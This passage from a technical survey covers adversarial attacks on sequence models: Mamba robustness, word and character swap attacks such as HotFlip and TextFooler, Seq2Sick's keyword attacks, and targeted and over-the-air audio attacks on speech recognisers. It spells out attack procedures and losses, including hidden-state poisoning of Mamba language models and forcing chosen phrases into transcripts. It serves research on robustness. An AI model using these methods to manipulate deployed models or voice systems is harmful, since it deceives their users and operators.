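Du and colleagues interpret this as a defensive capability of $\Delta$. But an attacker with full access can ignore that part of the gradient, so the Base model's accuracy under attack is at most 23.2%. Its lead over Swin then falls from 12.2 points to 1.6, and a stronger attack might put Swin ahead. Blocking the gradient through $A$ had no effect. Du and colleagues attribute this to a gradient that is hard to estimate, but a simpler explanation is that Mamba does not calculate $A$ from the input, so no gradient reaches the input through it.

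Recent results on other kinds of data are less favourable to Mamba. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts designed to disrupt the hidden state severely degrade Mamba language models but not transformers. It compares Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same text, so differences in scale or training data are unlikely to explain the gap.

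Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, applied FGSM to models that forecast share returns. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a Mamba model's squared error rose 17-fold, while a transformer's less than doubled. But neither model predicted returns better than a constant guess. Roy and colleagues rightly decline to rank the two designs, because a model that nearly ignores its input is hard to attack but useless.

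*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) examines SpaceTime, a state-space model for time series. If the model's nonlinear layers pass their inputs on unchanged, the forecast is a matrix $H$ times the input. The worst input change of Euclidean length 1 then shifts the forecast by a distance equal to the largest singular value of $H$. If the matrix that updates the state has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in size, the worst error can grow exponentially with the length of the input, as with $w = 1.05$.

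The experiment does not confirm the exponential growth. The error rose as the input got longer, but the largest eigenvalue of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, had a magnitude between 0.87 and 0.93.

Anand and Pappas also let an attacker make any change that does not set off an alarm. They compared PGD with an attack that only rescales the input and needs no access to the model. On a series of daily US births, the average forecasting error was 379 without an attack, 380 under PGD and 922 under rescaling. An attacker with full access could also have rescaled the input, so PGD fell far short of the worst case here.

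None of these comparisons includes an LSTM attacked under the same conditions, and none includes xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM. They therefore give no basis for ranking state-space models against gated recurrent networks.

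## How are attacks built when the input is text?

Gradient attacks require inputs that can change by small amounts, but words are discrete. An FGSM step on a word's embedding usually produces a vector that matches no word, so the attacker has to find a way to turn the result back into real text.

The simplest way is to take the word whose embedding lies nearest. *TextBugger* (2018) includes this combination as a baseline, with an FGSM step on the embeddings followed by a nearest-neighbour search. Short steps, however, have no effect. After a step $s$ from word $x$, another word $z$ is nearer than $x$ only if

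$$s \cdot (z - x) > \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - x \rVert_2^2,$$

which means that the part of the step pointing towards $z$ must cover more than half the distance. Suppose that $z$ is 4 away and that the cosine between the step and the direction to $z$ is 0.1. The step must then be longer than 20, or five times the distance to the word. With 128 numbers per embedding, FGSM needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.8 to go that far. A smaller $\varepsilon$ leaves the word unchanged, and a larger one may change most of the text at once, at distances where the linear approximation means little.

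*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) reports an FGSM attack that changed a classifier's answer but made the text unreadable. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) attributes such incoherent text to the nearest-neighbour method, which treats all words as equally vulnerable. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) describes one remedy, which involves treating the nearest words only as candidates and swapping them in one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable positions.

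An attack can also use a second network to generate the text. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) compresses a text into a vector, takes one FGSM step on that vector and uses a decoder to turn the result into tokens. The output always consists of real tokens, but $\varepsilon$ now limits the change to the vector, and a small change there may still change much of the sentence.

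### Matching the direction of the gradient

Papernot and colleagues avoided the step altogether and searched the dictionary for a word lying in a useful direction. Their attack on the film-review LSTM works as follows:

1. Choose a word in the review.
2. Find the slopes of the current class's score with respect to the 128 numbers in that word's embedding.
3. Search the dictionary for the word whose difference from the original best matches the direction that lowers the score, comparing only the signs of the coordinates.
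4. Swap it in, and repeat with other words until the classifier changes its answer.

The attack fooled the classifier on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. Because the loop has no limit on the number of swaps, the share of words changed, about 13%, is more informative than the success rate. Papernot and colleagues give no attack results for test reviews, on which the model's clean accuracy was only 78.21%, so the experiment does not show how many swaps an unseen review would need.

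Papernot and colleagues also did not require the altered text to keep its meaning or stay grammatical. In their example, the model's classification of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" changes to positive when "Excellent" replaces "I". A reader would still recognise the garbled sentence as a complaint. They left grammar to future work.

Papernot and colleagues used the forward derivative in this experiment and discussed FGSM only for continuous inputs, but later papers often describe the experiment as an FGSM attack. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) says the experiment used FGSM. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) calls it "based on" FGSM, and the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) lists it under FGSM. The two methods are easy to confuse because both take the sign of a slope.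 FGSM uses the slope of the loss and moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$. The text attack uses the slope of one class's score, has no $\varepsilon$, and always produces a word from the dictionary.

Behjati and colleagues take an ordinary gradient step and then choose the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result. They look for words that fool a classifier when inserted into any text, so they repeat this over many training examples. On a four-class set of news articles, inserting the word "abandonware" at the start of every article cut an LSTM's accuracy from 93.42% to 49.72%. Inserting three words cut it to 25.35%, about the same as random guessing.

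The position of the inserted word mattered greatly. Inserting one word at the end of the article left accuracy at 88.72%, so the influence of early inputs on the LSTM did not simply fade as it does in the recurrence with $w = 0.9$. A bidirectional LSTM, which also processes the text backwards, kept 89.07% accuracy with one word inserted at the beginning, though three words reduced it to 28.53%.

### Scoring every swap

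Comparing signs ignores how far a swap moves the embedding and how steep the loss is in each coordinate. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, use both. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, which contains a single 1. Swapping character $a$ for $b$ turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the rise in loss is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}} = g \cdot (e_b - e_a),$$

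where the derivatives are taken at the position of the swap, $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding there. One forward pass and one backward pass give the estimate for every character at every position.

Take embeddings of two numbers and a gradient of $(2, -1)$ at one position. The table compares three possible replacements.

| Replacement | $e_b - e_a$ | Estimated rise in loss | Signs matching $g$ |
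|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(0.05, -0.05)$ | 0.15 | 2 of 2 |
| B | $(0.9, 0.2)$ | 1.6 | 1 of 2 |
| C | $(-0.6, -0.1)$ | −1.1 | 1 of 2 |

HotFlip picks B, whereas a rule that only compares signs picks A, which hardly moves the embedding. But the gradient describes the loss near the original character, and B's embedding is far from that character's, so the true rise in loss may be far from the estimated 1.6.

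Errors of this kind accumulate if the attacker makes several swaps from one gradient. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and uses beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts at every stage. It scores a sequence of swaps by adding their estimates, each computed on the text as it stood at that point. A search for $r$ swaps needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. With a beam of 10, a search for 20 swaps needs around 200 of each, far fewer than running the model on every possible swap.

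HotFlip can also insert or delete characters. Inserting a letter pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so the method adds up the estimates for all the resulting changes. It then divides by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of changed positions, because otherwise edits near the start of a word would score highly just because they shift more letters.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier that reads characters with a convolutional network and passes the resulting word vectors to a two-layer LSTM. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters in an article. Using beam search of width 10, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong class. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted category of a story about Soweto from World news (57% confidence)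 to Science and Technology (95%). On average, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters to produce an error at 50% confidence.

The articles usually kept their meaning. Crowd workers sorted them into the four classes with a median accuracy of 87.49% before the attack and 85.71% after it. HotFlip helped preserve the meaning by allowing a change only if the new string was not a word in the vocabulary, since readers can usually work out what a misspelled word should be.

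Swapping whole words without changing the meaning is harder. For a film-review classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the original word and its replacement to have the same part of speech and embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the correctly classified test sentences. The classifier was a convolutional network, so this figure does not measure how vulnerable an LSTM is. The gap between this figure and the success rate for character swaps reflects a different model and task as well as stricter rules. Researchers now also use similar token-gradient searches on large language models.

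### Relaxing the problem and penalising the changes

Greedy and beam searches change one word at a time. Cheng and colleagues instead let every word move at once and use penalties to keep most of them in place. Their targets are sequence-to-sequence models, in which an encoder reads one text and a decoder writes another, such as a summary or a translation. With $\mathbb{W}$ for the set of all word embeddings, the attack minimises

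$$L(X+\delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w \in \mathbb{W}} \lVert x_i + \delta_i - w \rVert_2 ,$$

subject to every $x_i + \delta_i$ being a real word's embedding.

The first term is low when the attack achieves its goal. The second is the group lasso, which treats all the numbers in one word's embedding as a group and subtracts a fixed length from the change to each group. If that length is 0.5, a change of length 2 shrinks to 1.5, while a change of length 0.3 becomes zero and leaves the word unaltered. A penalty on the squared length would shrink every change but make few of them exactly zero, so nearly every word would be altered. The third term, which Cheng and colleagues call gradient regularisation, penalises changes that move an embedding into regions where there are no words.

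Each round takes a gradient step, shrinks the changes and then projects every position onto the nearest word. When Cheng and colleagues projected only at the end of the search, the attack failed on all 100 texts they tried.

They define two goals for the output. In a "non-overlapping" attack, the output must differ from the original at every position $t$. If $s_t$ is the original word and $z_t$ holds the decoder's scores, the loss is

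$$L = \sum_t \max\Big(-\kappa,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{v \neq s_t} z_t^{(v)}\Big).$$

If the original word scores 7 and the best alternative scores 5, that position adds 2 to the loss. Once the alternative leads by the margin $\kappa$, increasing its lead no longer lowers the loss, so the search can move on to other positions.

In a keyword attack, chosen words must appear somewhere in the output. The loss for each keyword is computed at the position where that keyword is closest to having the top score. Two keywords could end up with the same position, so a mask excludes any position that a keyword already occupies.

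The models were LSTMs with attention in the decoder. The table shows results for summarizing news sentences that averaged 30.1 words and for translating English sentences that averaged 11.5 words into German.

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translations: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping output | 86.0% | 2.17 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| 1 keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
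| 2 keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The non-overlapping goal is weaker than its name suggests, because it only rules out repeating a word in the same position. One attack changed a summary from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which still contains "a", "the" and "world" in different positions. An attack could meet this condition by adding a word at the front of a summary, without changing the summary's meaning.

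Some keyword attacks succeed by putting the target's meaning into the input. To make a summary contain "police arrest", one attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". A summary of the changed text that mentions police and an arrest is not obviously a mistake.

Cheng and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to check whether altered sentences kept their meaning, and 2.2% of 500 changed sentiment. This is weak evidence that meaning was preserved, because sentences on unrelated subjects, such as Korea and detectives, can have the same sentiment. Their other check used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. On one news dataset, perplexity rose from 102 to 114 for the non-overlapping attack and to 352 for the two-keyword attack, so their conclusion that the altered sentences keep their original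 syntax is hard to accept for the latter.

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) proposes a stricter criterion, that an adversarial example must preserve the meaning of the input while destroying the meaning of the output. It also reports that chrF, which measures shared runs of characters, agrees with human judgements of meaning significantly better than the more common BLEU, which measures shared runs of words. Cheng and colleagues had used BLEU to argue that their altered inputs stayed close to the originals.

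### Are sequence-to-sequence models intrinsically more robust?

Despite these success rates, Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers, for two reasons. The input is discrete, so the attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes and readers notice the changes more easily. The output space is also almost infinite, so forcing the model to produce a particular sentence is much harder than forcing a classifier to choose a particular label out of ten or a thousand.

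Discrete inputs restrict attacks on text classifiers as much as attacks on sequence-to-sequence models, so the restriction comes from the text rather than the type of model. Whether a reader notices a change also doesn't affect how the model responds to it.

The large output space makes an exact target harder to reach, but it also gives the model far more ways to be wrong. Models look fragile under an untargeted attack, which needs only some difference in the output. Cheng and colleagues dismiss this attack as trivial and say their method easily succeeds on 100% of inputs. They also cite a 98.8% success rate for a HotFlip attack that changes one word in the input of a translation model.

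*Seq2Sick* does not fairly compare classifiers with sequence-to-sequence models, which would require attacking both on the same texts, with the same budget and comparable goals. It reports that the one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate against a transformer than against an LSTM. BLEU was also 0.13 lower, which means the attack had to alter the inputs more. The transformer used subwords while the LSTM used whole words, so the design of the network may not explain the difference. The experiments support a narrower claim, that it is hard to force several chosen words into an output with this attack.

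### Staying in embedding space

An attack can use the gradient directly if it perturbs the word embeddings and doesn't have to map them back to real words. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, did this to train better LSTM classifiers. They join all the embeddings in a text into one vector and take an $L_2$ fast gradient step, with a single limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the perturbation to the whole text. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss on the perturbed embeddings.

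This training could fail if the network learned embeddings so large that a change of length $\varepsilon$ no longer mattered. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every coordinate of the embeddings to mean 0 and variance 1, weighting each word by its frequency when they compute the mean and variance.

They also use a variant called virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's own output probabilities, so it can also learn from reviews that nobody has labelled. On the IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled training reviews, the error rates on unaltered test reviews were:

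| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, all reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |

A re-implementation in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) produced similar error rates of 6.12% and 5.69%. On the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, however, virtual adversarial training raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, perhaps because the unlabelled reviews far outnumbered the labelled ones and dominated the training.

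The training also changed which words lay close together. In the baseline, "bad" was among the three nearest neighbours of "good" because both fit into the same kinds of sentence. After adversarial training, it was the 19th nearest. Words with opposite sentiments have to move apart so that a small movement does not reverse the sentiment of a review.

These gains are in ordinary accuracy. Miyato and colleagues say they do not intend the method as a defence, because the perturbed embeddings do not match any words and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

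Their perturbations are much smaller than most word swaps. When they compared training methods on IMDB, they limited the total length of each perturbation to 5. Each embedding there has 256 numbers. After rescaling, a typical embedding has a length of about 16, and two unrelated words lie about 23 apart. Even if the whole perturbation were applied to one word, the original would remain the nearest word unless another lay within 10. Close synonyms may be that near, but most words are not.

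Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the difference directly. They adapted the embedding method to characters, trained their news classifier with it, and then attacked it with real character swaps. For comparison, they trained other copies of the classifier on random swaps and on swaps generated by HotFlip. The last column can be calculated from the other two if the success rate counts only articles that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack.

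| Training | Clean error | HotFlip success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Random character swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

Training on perturbed embeddings helped somewhat, but training on real swaps helped much more. Even the best model failed on most articles, partly because HotFlip used beam search in the test but trained with a faster method that made all the swaps from a single gradient.

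A successful attack in embedding space therefore does not show that any typed text would fool the classifier. But a proof that no point in a region of that space changes the classifier's answer also shows that no permitted replacement changes it, if the region is large enough to contain the embeddings of all permitted replacements.

### Does the changed text keep its meaning?

An edit that reverses the meaning of a text can make the model's new answer correct, so it should not count as a successful attack. Many published success rates depend on an automatic filter meant to exclude such edits, and the filter's strictness can affect the rate more than the choice of attack does.

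*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four conditions that an attacker may have to meet. The altered text may need to keep its meaning, remain grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or avoid looking altered. Which conditions apply depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, whereas people sharing an illegal document may not care that it looks altered.

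Morris and colleagues then examined TextFooler, an attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It replaces words with near-synonyms, starting with the most important ones, and needs only the model's outputs. In the original evaluation, two judges rated whether the new sentences were similar to the old ones, using 100 sentences per task. Morris and colleagues objected that two sentences can seem similar just because they share most of their words, so they asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". In one example, it changed a "riveting" ride to a "baffling" one. GeneticAttack, which they had run against an LSTM, averaged 2.70.

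To test how requiring valid examples would affect the attack's success rate, they tightened TextFooler's filters until judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The minimum cosine similarity between swapped words rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the similarity between whole sentences had to reach 0.98, and a grammar checker rejected text with new errors. The table gives success rates against BERT, a transformer language model, on three sets of reviews and two tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and MNLI).

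| Dataset | Original filters | Strict filters | Strict, without the word-similarity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The word-similarity rule accounts for most of the drop. Removing the grammar checker instead of that rule raised the success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset.

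These lower rates do not show that BERT is robust to all changes that preserve meaning. Strict filters also reject some harmless swaps, and the attack tries only synonyms, so rewording the whole sentence might still fool the model. Under the same strict rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of inputs from the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, but needed over 160 times as many queries.

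If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible replacements, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. Twenty words with five replacements each give about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$, so no search can try them all. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the search method from the effect of the rules for valid changes. On Yelp reviews with BERT, ten search methods had success rates between 29.9% and 47.2% under one set of rules. When the source of replacement words and the filters were changed, the success rate of the same simple greedy search rose from 39.5% to 63.2% under a second set of rules and 93.2% under a third. A success rate for a text attack is therefore hard to interpret without the rules for valid changes, which are part of the threat model.

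The largest human check among these studies had more mixed results. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks on 378 people. Participants' judgments of sentiment matched the official label for 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals. About 28% of the supposed successes therefore failed the check, but the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of that, because people also disagreed with the label on 11% of the originals.

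Participants' accuracy at identifying the correct sentiment varied widely by attack. It was only 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 85.9% for TextFooler, which was not significantly below their accuracy on the original reviews. The TextFooler result is compatible with the low ratings that Morris and colleagues collected, because those ratings measured whether the meaning was preserved, not just the sentiment. A review can lose its exact meaning and remain clearly positive, in which case a classifier that labels it negative is still wrong. Most of TextFooler's successes therefore count if an attack only has to preserve sentiment, but many fail the stricter requirement of preserving meaning.

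Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues also identified 60.3% of the attacked reviews as computer-altered, which matters if a person, as well as the model, reads the text.

Some of this damage may come from word substitution itself. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to write adversarial examples under constraints similar to those on the algorithms. Other people judged these examples to be about as natural and grammatical as the machine-made ones.

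## How well do gradient attacks work on speech, sensor data and time series?

A sound recording or sensor trace is a sequence of numbers, and a small change to those numbers gives another valid recording. An attacker can therefore apply an FGSM or PGD step directly, without having to search for real words, as they would with text. Speech adds difficulties because most recognisers transform the sound before it reaches the network, and the training data do not show which part of a recording matches which letter.

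### Measuring loudness

Audio researchers usually measure a perturbation in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale of relative loudness. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, compare the peak of the change with the peak of the recording:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}.$$

A perturbation whose peak is 1% of the signal's peak has a relative level of −40 dB, and one whose peak is 10% has a level of −20 dB. A limit in decibels is thus an $L_\infty$ budget proportional to the signal's peak. A slammed door in an otherwise quiet recording raises the budget everywhere, including the pauses, where listeners notice noise most easily.

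Other researchers use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average power of the recording with that of the perturbation. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) require a ratio of at least 27 dB and enforce this by limiting the change to each sample to about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square value. If a recording's peak is five times its root-mean-square value, this limit is about −41 dB on Carlini and Wagner's scale.

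### Attacking through the preprocessing

Speech recordings often contain 16,000 samples per second. Many recognisers first cut the sound into short frames and describe each frame by its strength in different frequency bands. If $\phi$ is this transformation, the chain rule gives the gradient at the waveform:

$$\nabla_x J(\phi(x), y) = \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\phi} J(\phi(x), y).$$

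An attacker who perturbs the features $\phi(x)$ needs only the second factor, but must then turn the altered features back into sound, which is hard to do without distorting it. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a common choice, reduce a frame of 160 to 320 samples to 13 to 39 numbers. Gong and Poellabauer found that rebuilding speech from unaltered MFCCs distorted it as much as a waveform attack with $\varepsilon = 0.101$ (*Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, 2017). Their own waveform attack reduced every classifier they tested to guessing at a smaller $\varepsilon$ of 0.08.

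It makes sense to treat the preprocessing as part of the attacked system and differentiate through it. Some preprocessing steps have no useful gradient, such as MP3 compression, because they round numbers. Carlini and Wagner ran the real compression on the forward pass and computed gradients on the backward pass as if it changed nothing. Individual gradient steps were probably wrong, but they averaged out well enough to produce examples that still worked after compression, with about 15 dB more distortion.

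### Classifying voices

Gong and Poellabauer attacked networks that predict a speaker's gender, emotion or identity from six seconds of raw audio, or 96,000 samples. Their target, WaveRNN, summarises each 40-millisecond frame with convolutional layers and passes the summaries to an LSTM. The gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples, or 3.75 seconds.

They believe this problem is inherent to recurrent networks, but their proof has a gap. The proof bounds each state-to-state factor by 1 because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. This leaves out the weight matrix $W$, which can make the factor larger than 1.

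To get round the problem, they trained a substitute, WaveCNN, with convolutional layers in place of the LSTM. They generated adversarial examples on WaveCNN with two FGSM steps and tested them on both networks.

| Task | $\varepsilon$ | WaveCNN error, before and after | WaveRNN error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 2 classes | 0.02 | 12%, 25% | 12%, 31% |
| Emotion, 2 classes | 0.015 | 15%, 42.5% | 16%, 48% |
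| Speaker, 4 classes | 0.032 | 29%, 44% | 31%, 62% |

The adversarial examples did more damage to WaveRNN, the recurrent network, than to the network they were built on. If a direct attack on WaveRNN did less damage than these examples because of vanishing gradients, that would be gradient masking. Gong and Poellabauer give no error rates for a direct attack, so their results don't show whether this happens.

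The paper also describes 50% as the upper bound on the error rate with two classes, but that is the error rate of guessing. An attack that always succeeded would reach 100%. The table probably understates how vulnerable WaveRNN was, because the attack used only two gradient steps and a substitute model.

The changes rarely misled people. Ten listeners heard five adversarial examples with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. They identified the emotion every time and the gender 98% of the time, and they judged every example natural speech. For speech rebuilt from MFCCs without any attack, they identified the gender 58% of the time and judged only 6% of the examples natural.

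### Matching sound to letters

DeepSpeech, a recogniser built on LSTMs, assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol (–) at each frame. To get a transcript, the decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Many frame-by-frame sequences, called alignments, produce the same transcript. With three frames, "ab" has five alignments: "aab", "abb", "–ab", "a–b" and "ab–".

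Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds up their probabilities. If $f(x)^i_k$ is the probability of symbol $k$ at frame $i$, and $\Pi(p)$ is the set of alignments of phrase $p$, the loss is

$$\text{CTC}(x, p) = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i}.$$

A standard algorithm computes this sum without listing every alignment. The attacker can therefore raise the loss for the correct transcript, or lower it for a chosen one, without deciding where each letter falls in the audio.

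The CTC loss stands in for the word error rate (WER), the error that users care about, because WER changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. WER is the number of words that the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Insertions can push it above 100%.

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, built a smooth substitute. For a correct transcript $y$ and a wrong one $\hat{y}$, with scores $g(x,y)$ and $g(x,\hat{y})$, their loss is

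$$\Pr_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\, g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma \,\big] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y).$$

The first factor rises smoothly as the wrong transcript's score increases relative to the correct one's. The second is the word error rate between the two transcripts, which stays fixed while the attacker computes the gradient. The product never exceeds the word error rate and approaches it as the model grows more confident in the wrong transcript.

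They tested it on a recogniser with two convolutional layers and seven bidirectional LSTM layers, using 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The recogniser's word error rate on clean recordings was 12%. They used "Forty Two" as the wrong transcript throughout. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the smallest budget they report, attacks with the Houdini loss produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high as attacks with CTC did.

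In a listening test, about 100 people heard an original and an altered recording, then said which of the two a third recording matched. They were right 53.73% of the time, and Cisse and colleagues conclude that this does not differ significantly from guessing. But at least nine people judged each of the 100 samples. With 900 independent answers, 53.73% would be about 2.2 standard errors above 50%, so some listeners may have heard a faint difference.

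Targeted attacks on the speech recogniser worked poorly. When the target sounded similar to the original, the output moved closer to the target but did not match it. For the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded different, the output was wrong but did not resemble the target much. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks are much harder on speech systems than on vision systems.

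### Choosing the whole transcript

Six months later, Carlini and Wagner produced exact target transcripts on every attempt. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech with full access to the model, using 100 recordings and ten random wrong phrases for each. A single misspelling counted as failure. For a target phrase $t$, they solved

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC}(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

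The attack began with a loose limit $\tau$, lowered it each time the search succeeded, and stopped when the search failed. Producing one example took up to 5,000 iterations and about an hour of computing, but running ten together reduced the time to a few minutes each. The mean distortion was −31 dB, and 95% of the examples ranged from −45 dB to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is 18% of the recording's peak.

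CTC wastes some of this effort. If the target is "ABCD" and the model already outputs "ABCX", the loss still falls when the attacker makes the "A" more certain, although only the "X" needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the alignment $\pi$ from their first successful example, held it fixed, and adapted the margin loss from their image attack to each frame:

$$\ell_i = \max\Big(\max_{k \neq \pi_i} f(x+\delta)^i_k - f(x+\delta)^i_{\pi_i},\; 0\Big).$$

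The paper prints the difference with its terms swapped, which would penalise frames that are already right, but its description matches this version. Each frame also has its own weight $c_i$, because some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single weight large enough for the hard ones would be too large for the rest.

| Goal | Mean distortion | Peak relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
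| Chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen phrase, margin loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second, the most the model can output | −18 dB | 13% |
| Chosen phrase from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The decoder is part of the attacked system, as is the preprocessing. The margin-loss result holds only for greedy decoding, which picks the most likely symbol at every frame. Under beam search, which compares several alignments, the output was often close to the target but did not match it exactly.

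Removing speech took much less distortion than replacing it, which may explain why longer recordings were easier to attack. In a longer recording, the attacker can silence unwanted sounds and keep those that fit the target, but a short recording may not contain enough sounds to reuse.

In Carlini and Wagner's tests, a single FGSM step could not produce a chosen phrase. In one example, the CTC loss at first fell faster along the FGSM direction than along the direction of a known adversarial example, but it soon levelled off well above the value needed to produce that phrase. They attribute this to the nonlinearity of the preprocessing and the many LSTM steps, and conclude that linearity "does not hold on the audio domain". That conclusion is too broad for this evidence, because FGSM did cause untargeted errors in their tests, though with more distortion than the iterated attack. Producing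 an entire phrase without a misspelling is also far harder than changing one image label, so the choice of goal may explain part of the difference between audio and images.

### Playing the attack through the air

These examples stopped working when Carlini and Wagner played them through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them. Even a little random noise could stop the model from producing the target transcript. Making an example withstand synthetic noise at −30 dB required about 10 dB more distortion, and a real room also adds echoes.

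Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, model the journey through a room as a convolution, in which the microphone receives a sum of delayed and weakened copies of the sound. The weights of these copies form the room impulse response $h$. Convolution is linear, so the gradient passes through it easily, but the attacker rarely knows the room. The usual answer is to average over many simulated rooms:

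$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_h\big[\ell(h * (x + \delta),\, t)\big] \quad \text{subject to a limit on } \delta.$$

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) simulates rooms using their dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the time echoes take to fade.

Cisse and colleagues had already played a few adversarial clips to Google Voice on an Android phone, without access to its model, and the transcripts became much worse. This showed that untargeted errors could survive playback, but a success rate can't be estimated from a few selected clips. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) claims the first over-the-air attack on a recurrent recogniser as complex as DeepSpeech. According to *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), Chen and Sakuma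 later reported success at up to 6 metres, even with no line of sight between loudspeaker and listener.

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), each experiment plays one attack recording ten times through a portable speaker and records it with a laptop. The average over those ten trials measures how reliably that recording works on that equipment, but it is weak evidence about other phrases, rooms or microphones.

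### Current speech recognisers

Many current speech recognisers are transformers, so results on them do not carry over to LSTMs. Nafez and colleagues attacked two versions of Whisper, wav2vec2 and MMS, all transformers. Companies often take such a public model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. The attackers had full access only to the public model. They ran an iterated attack with momentum on it, and they neither queried the private version nor took part in training it.

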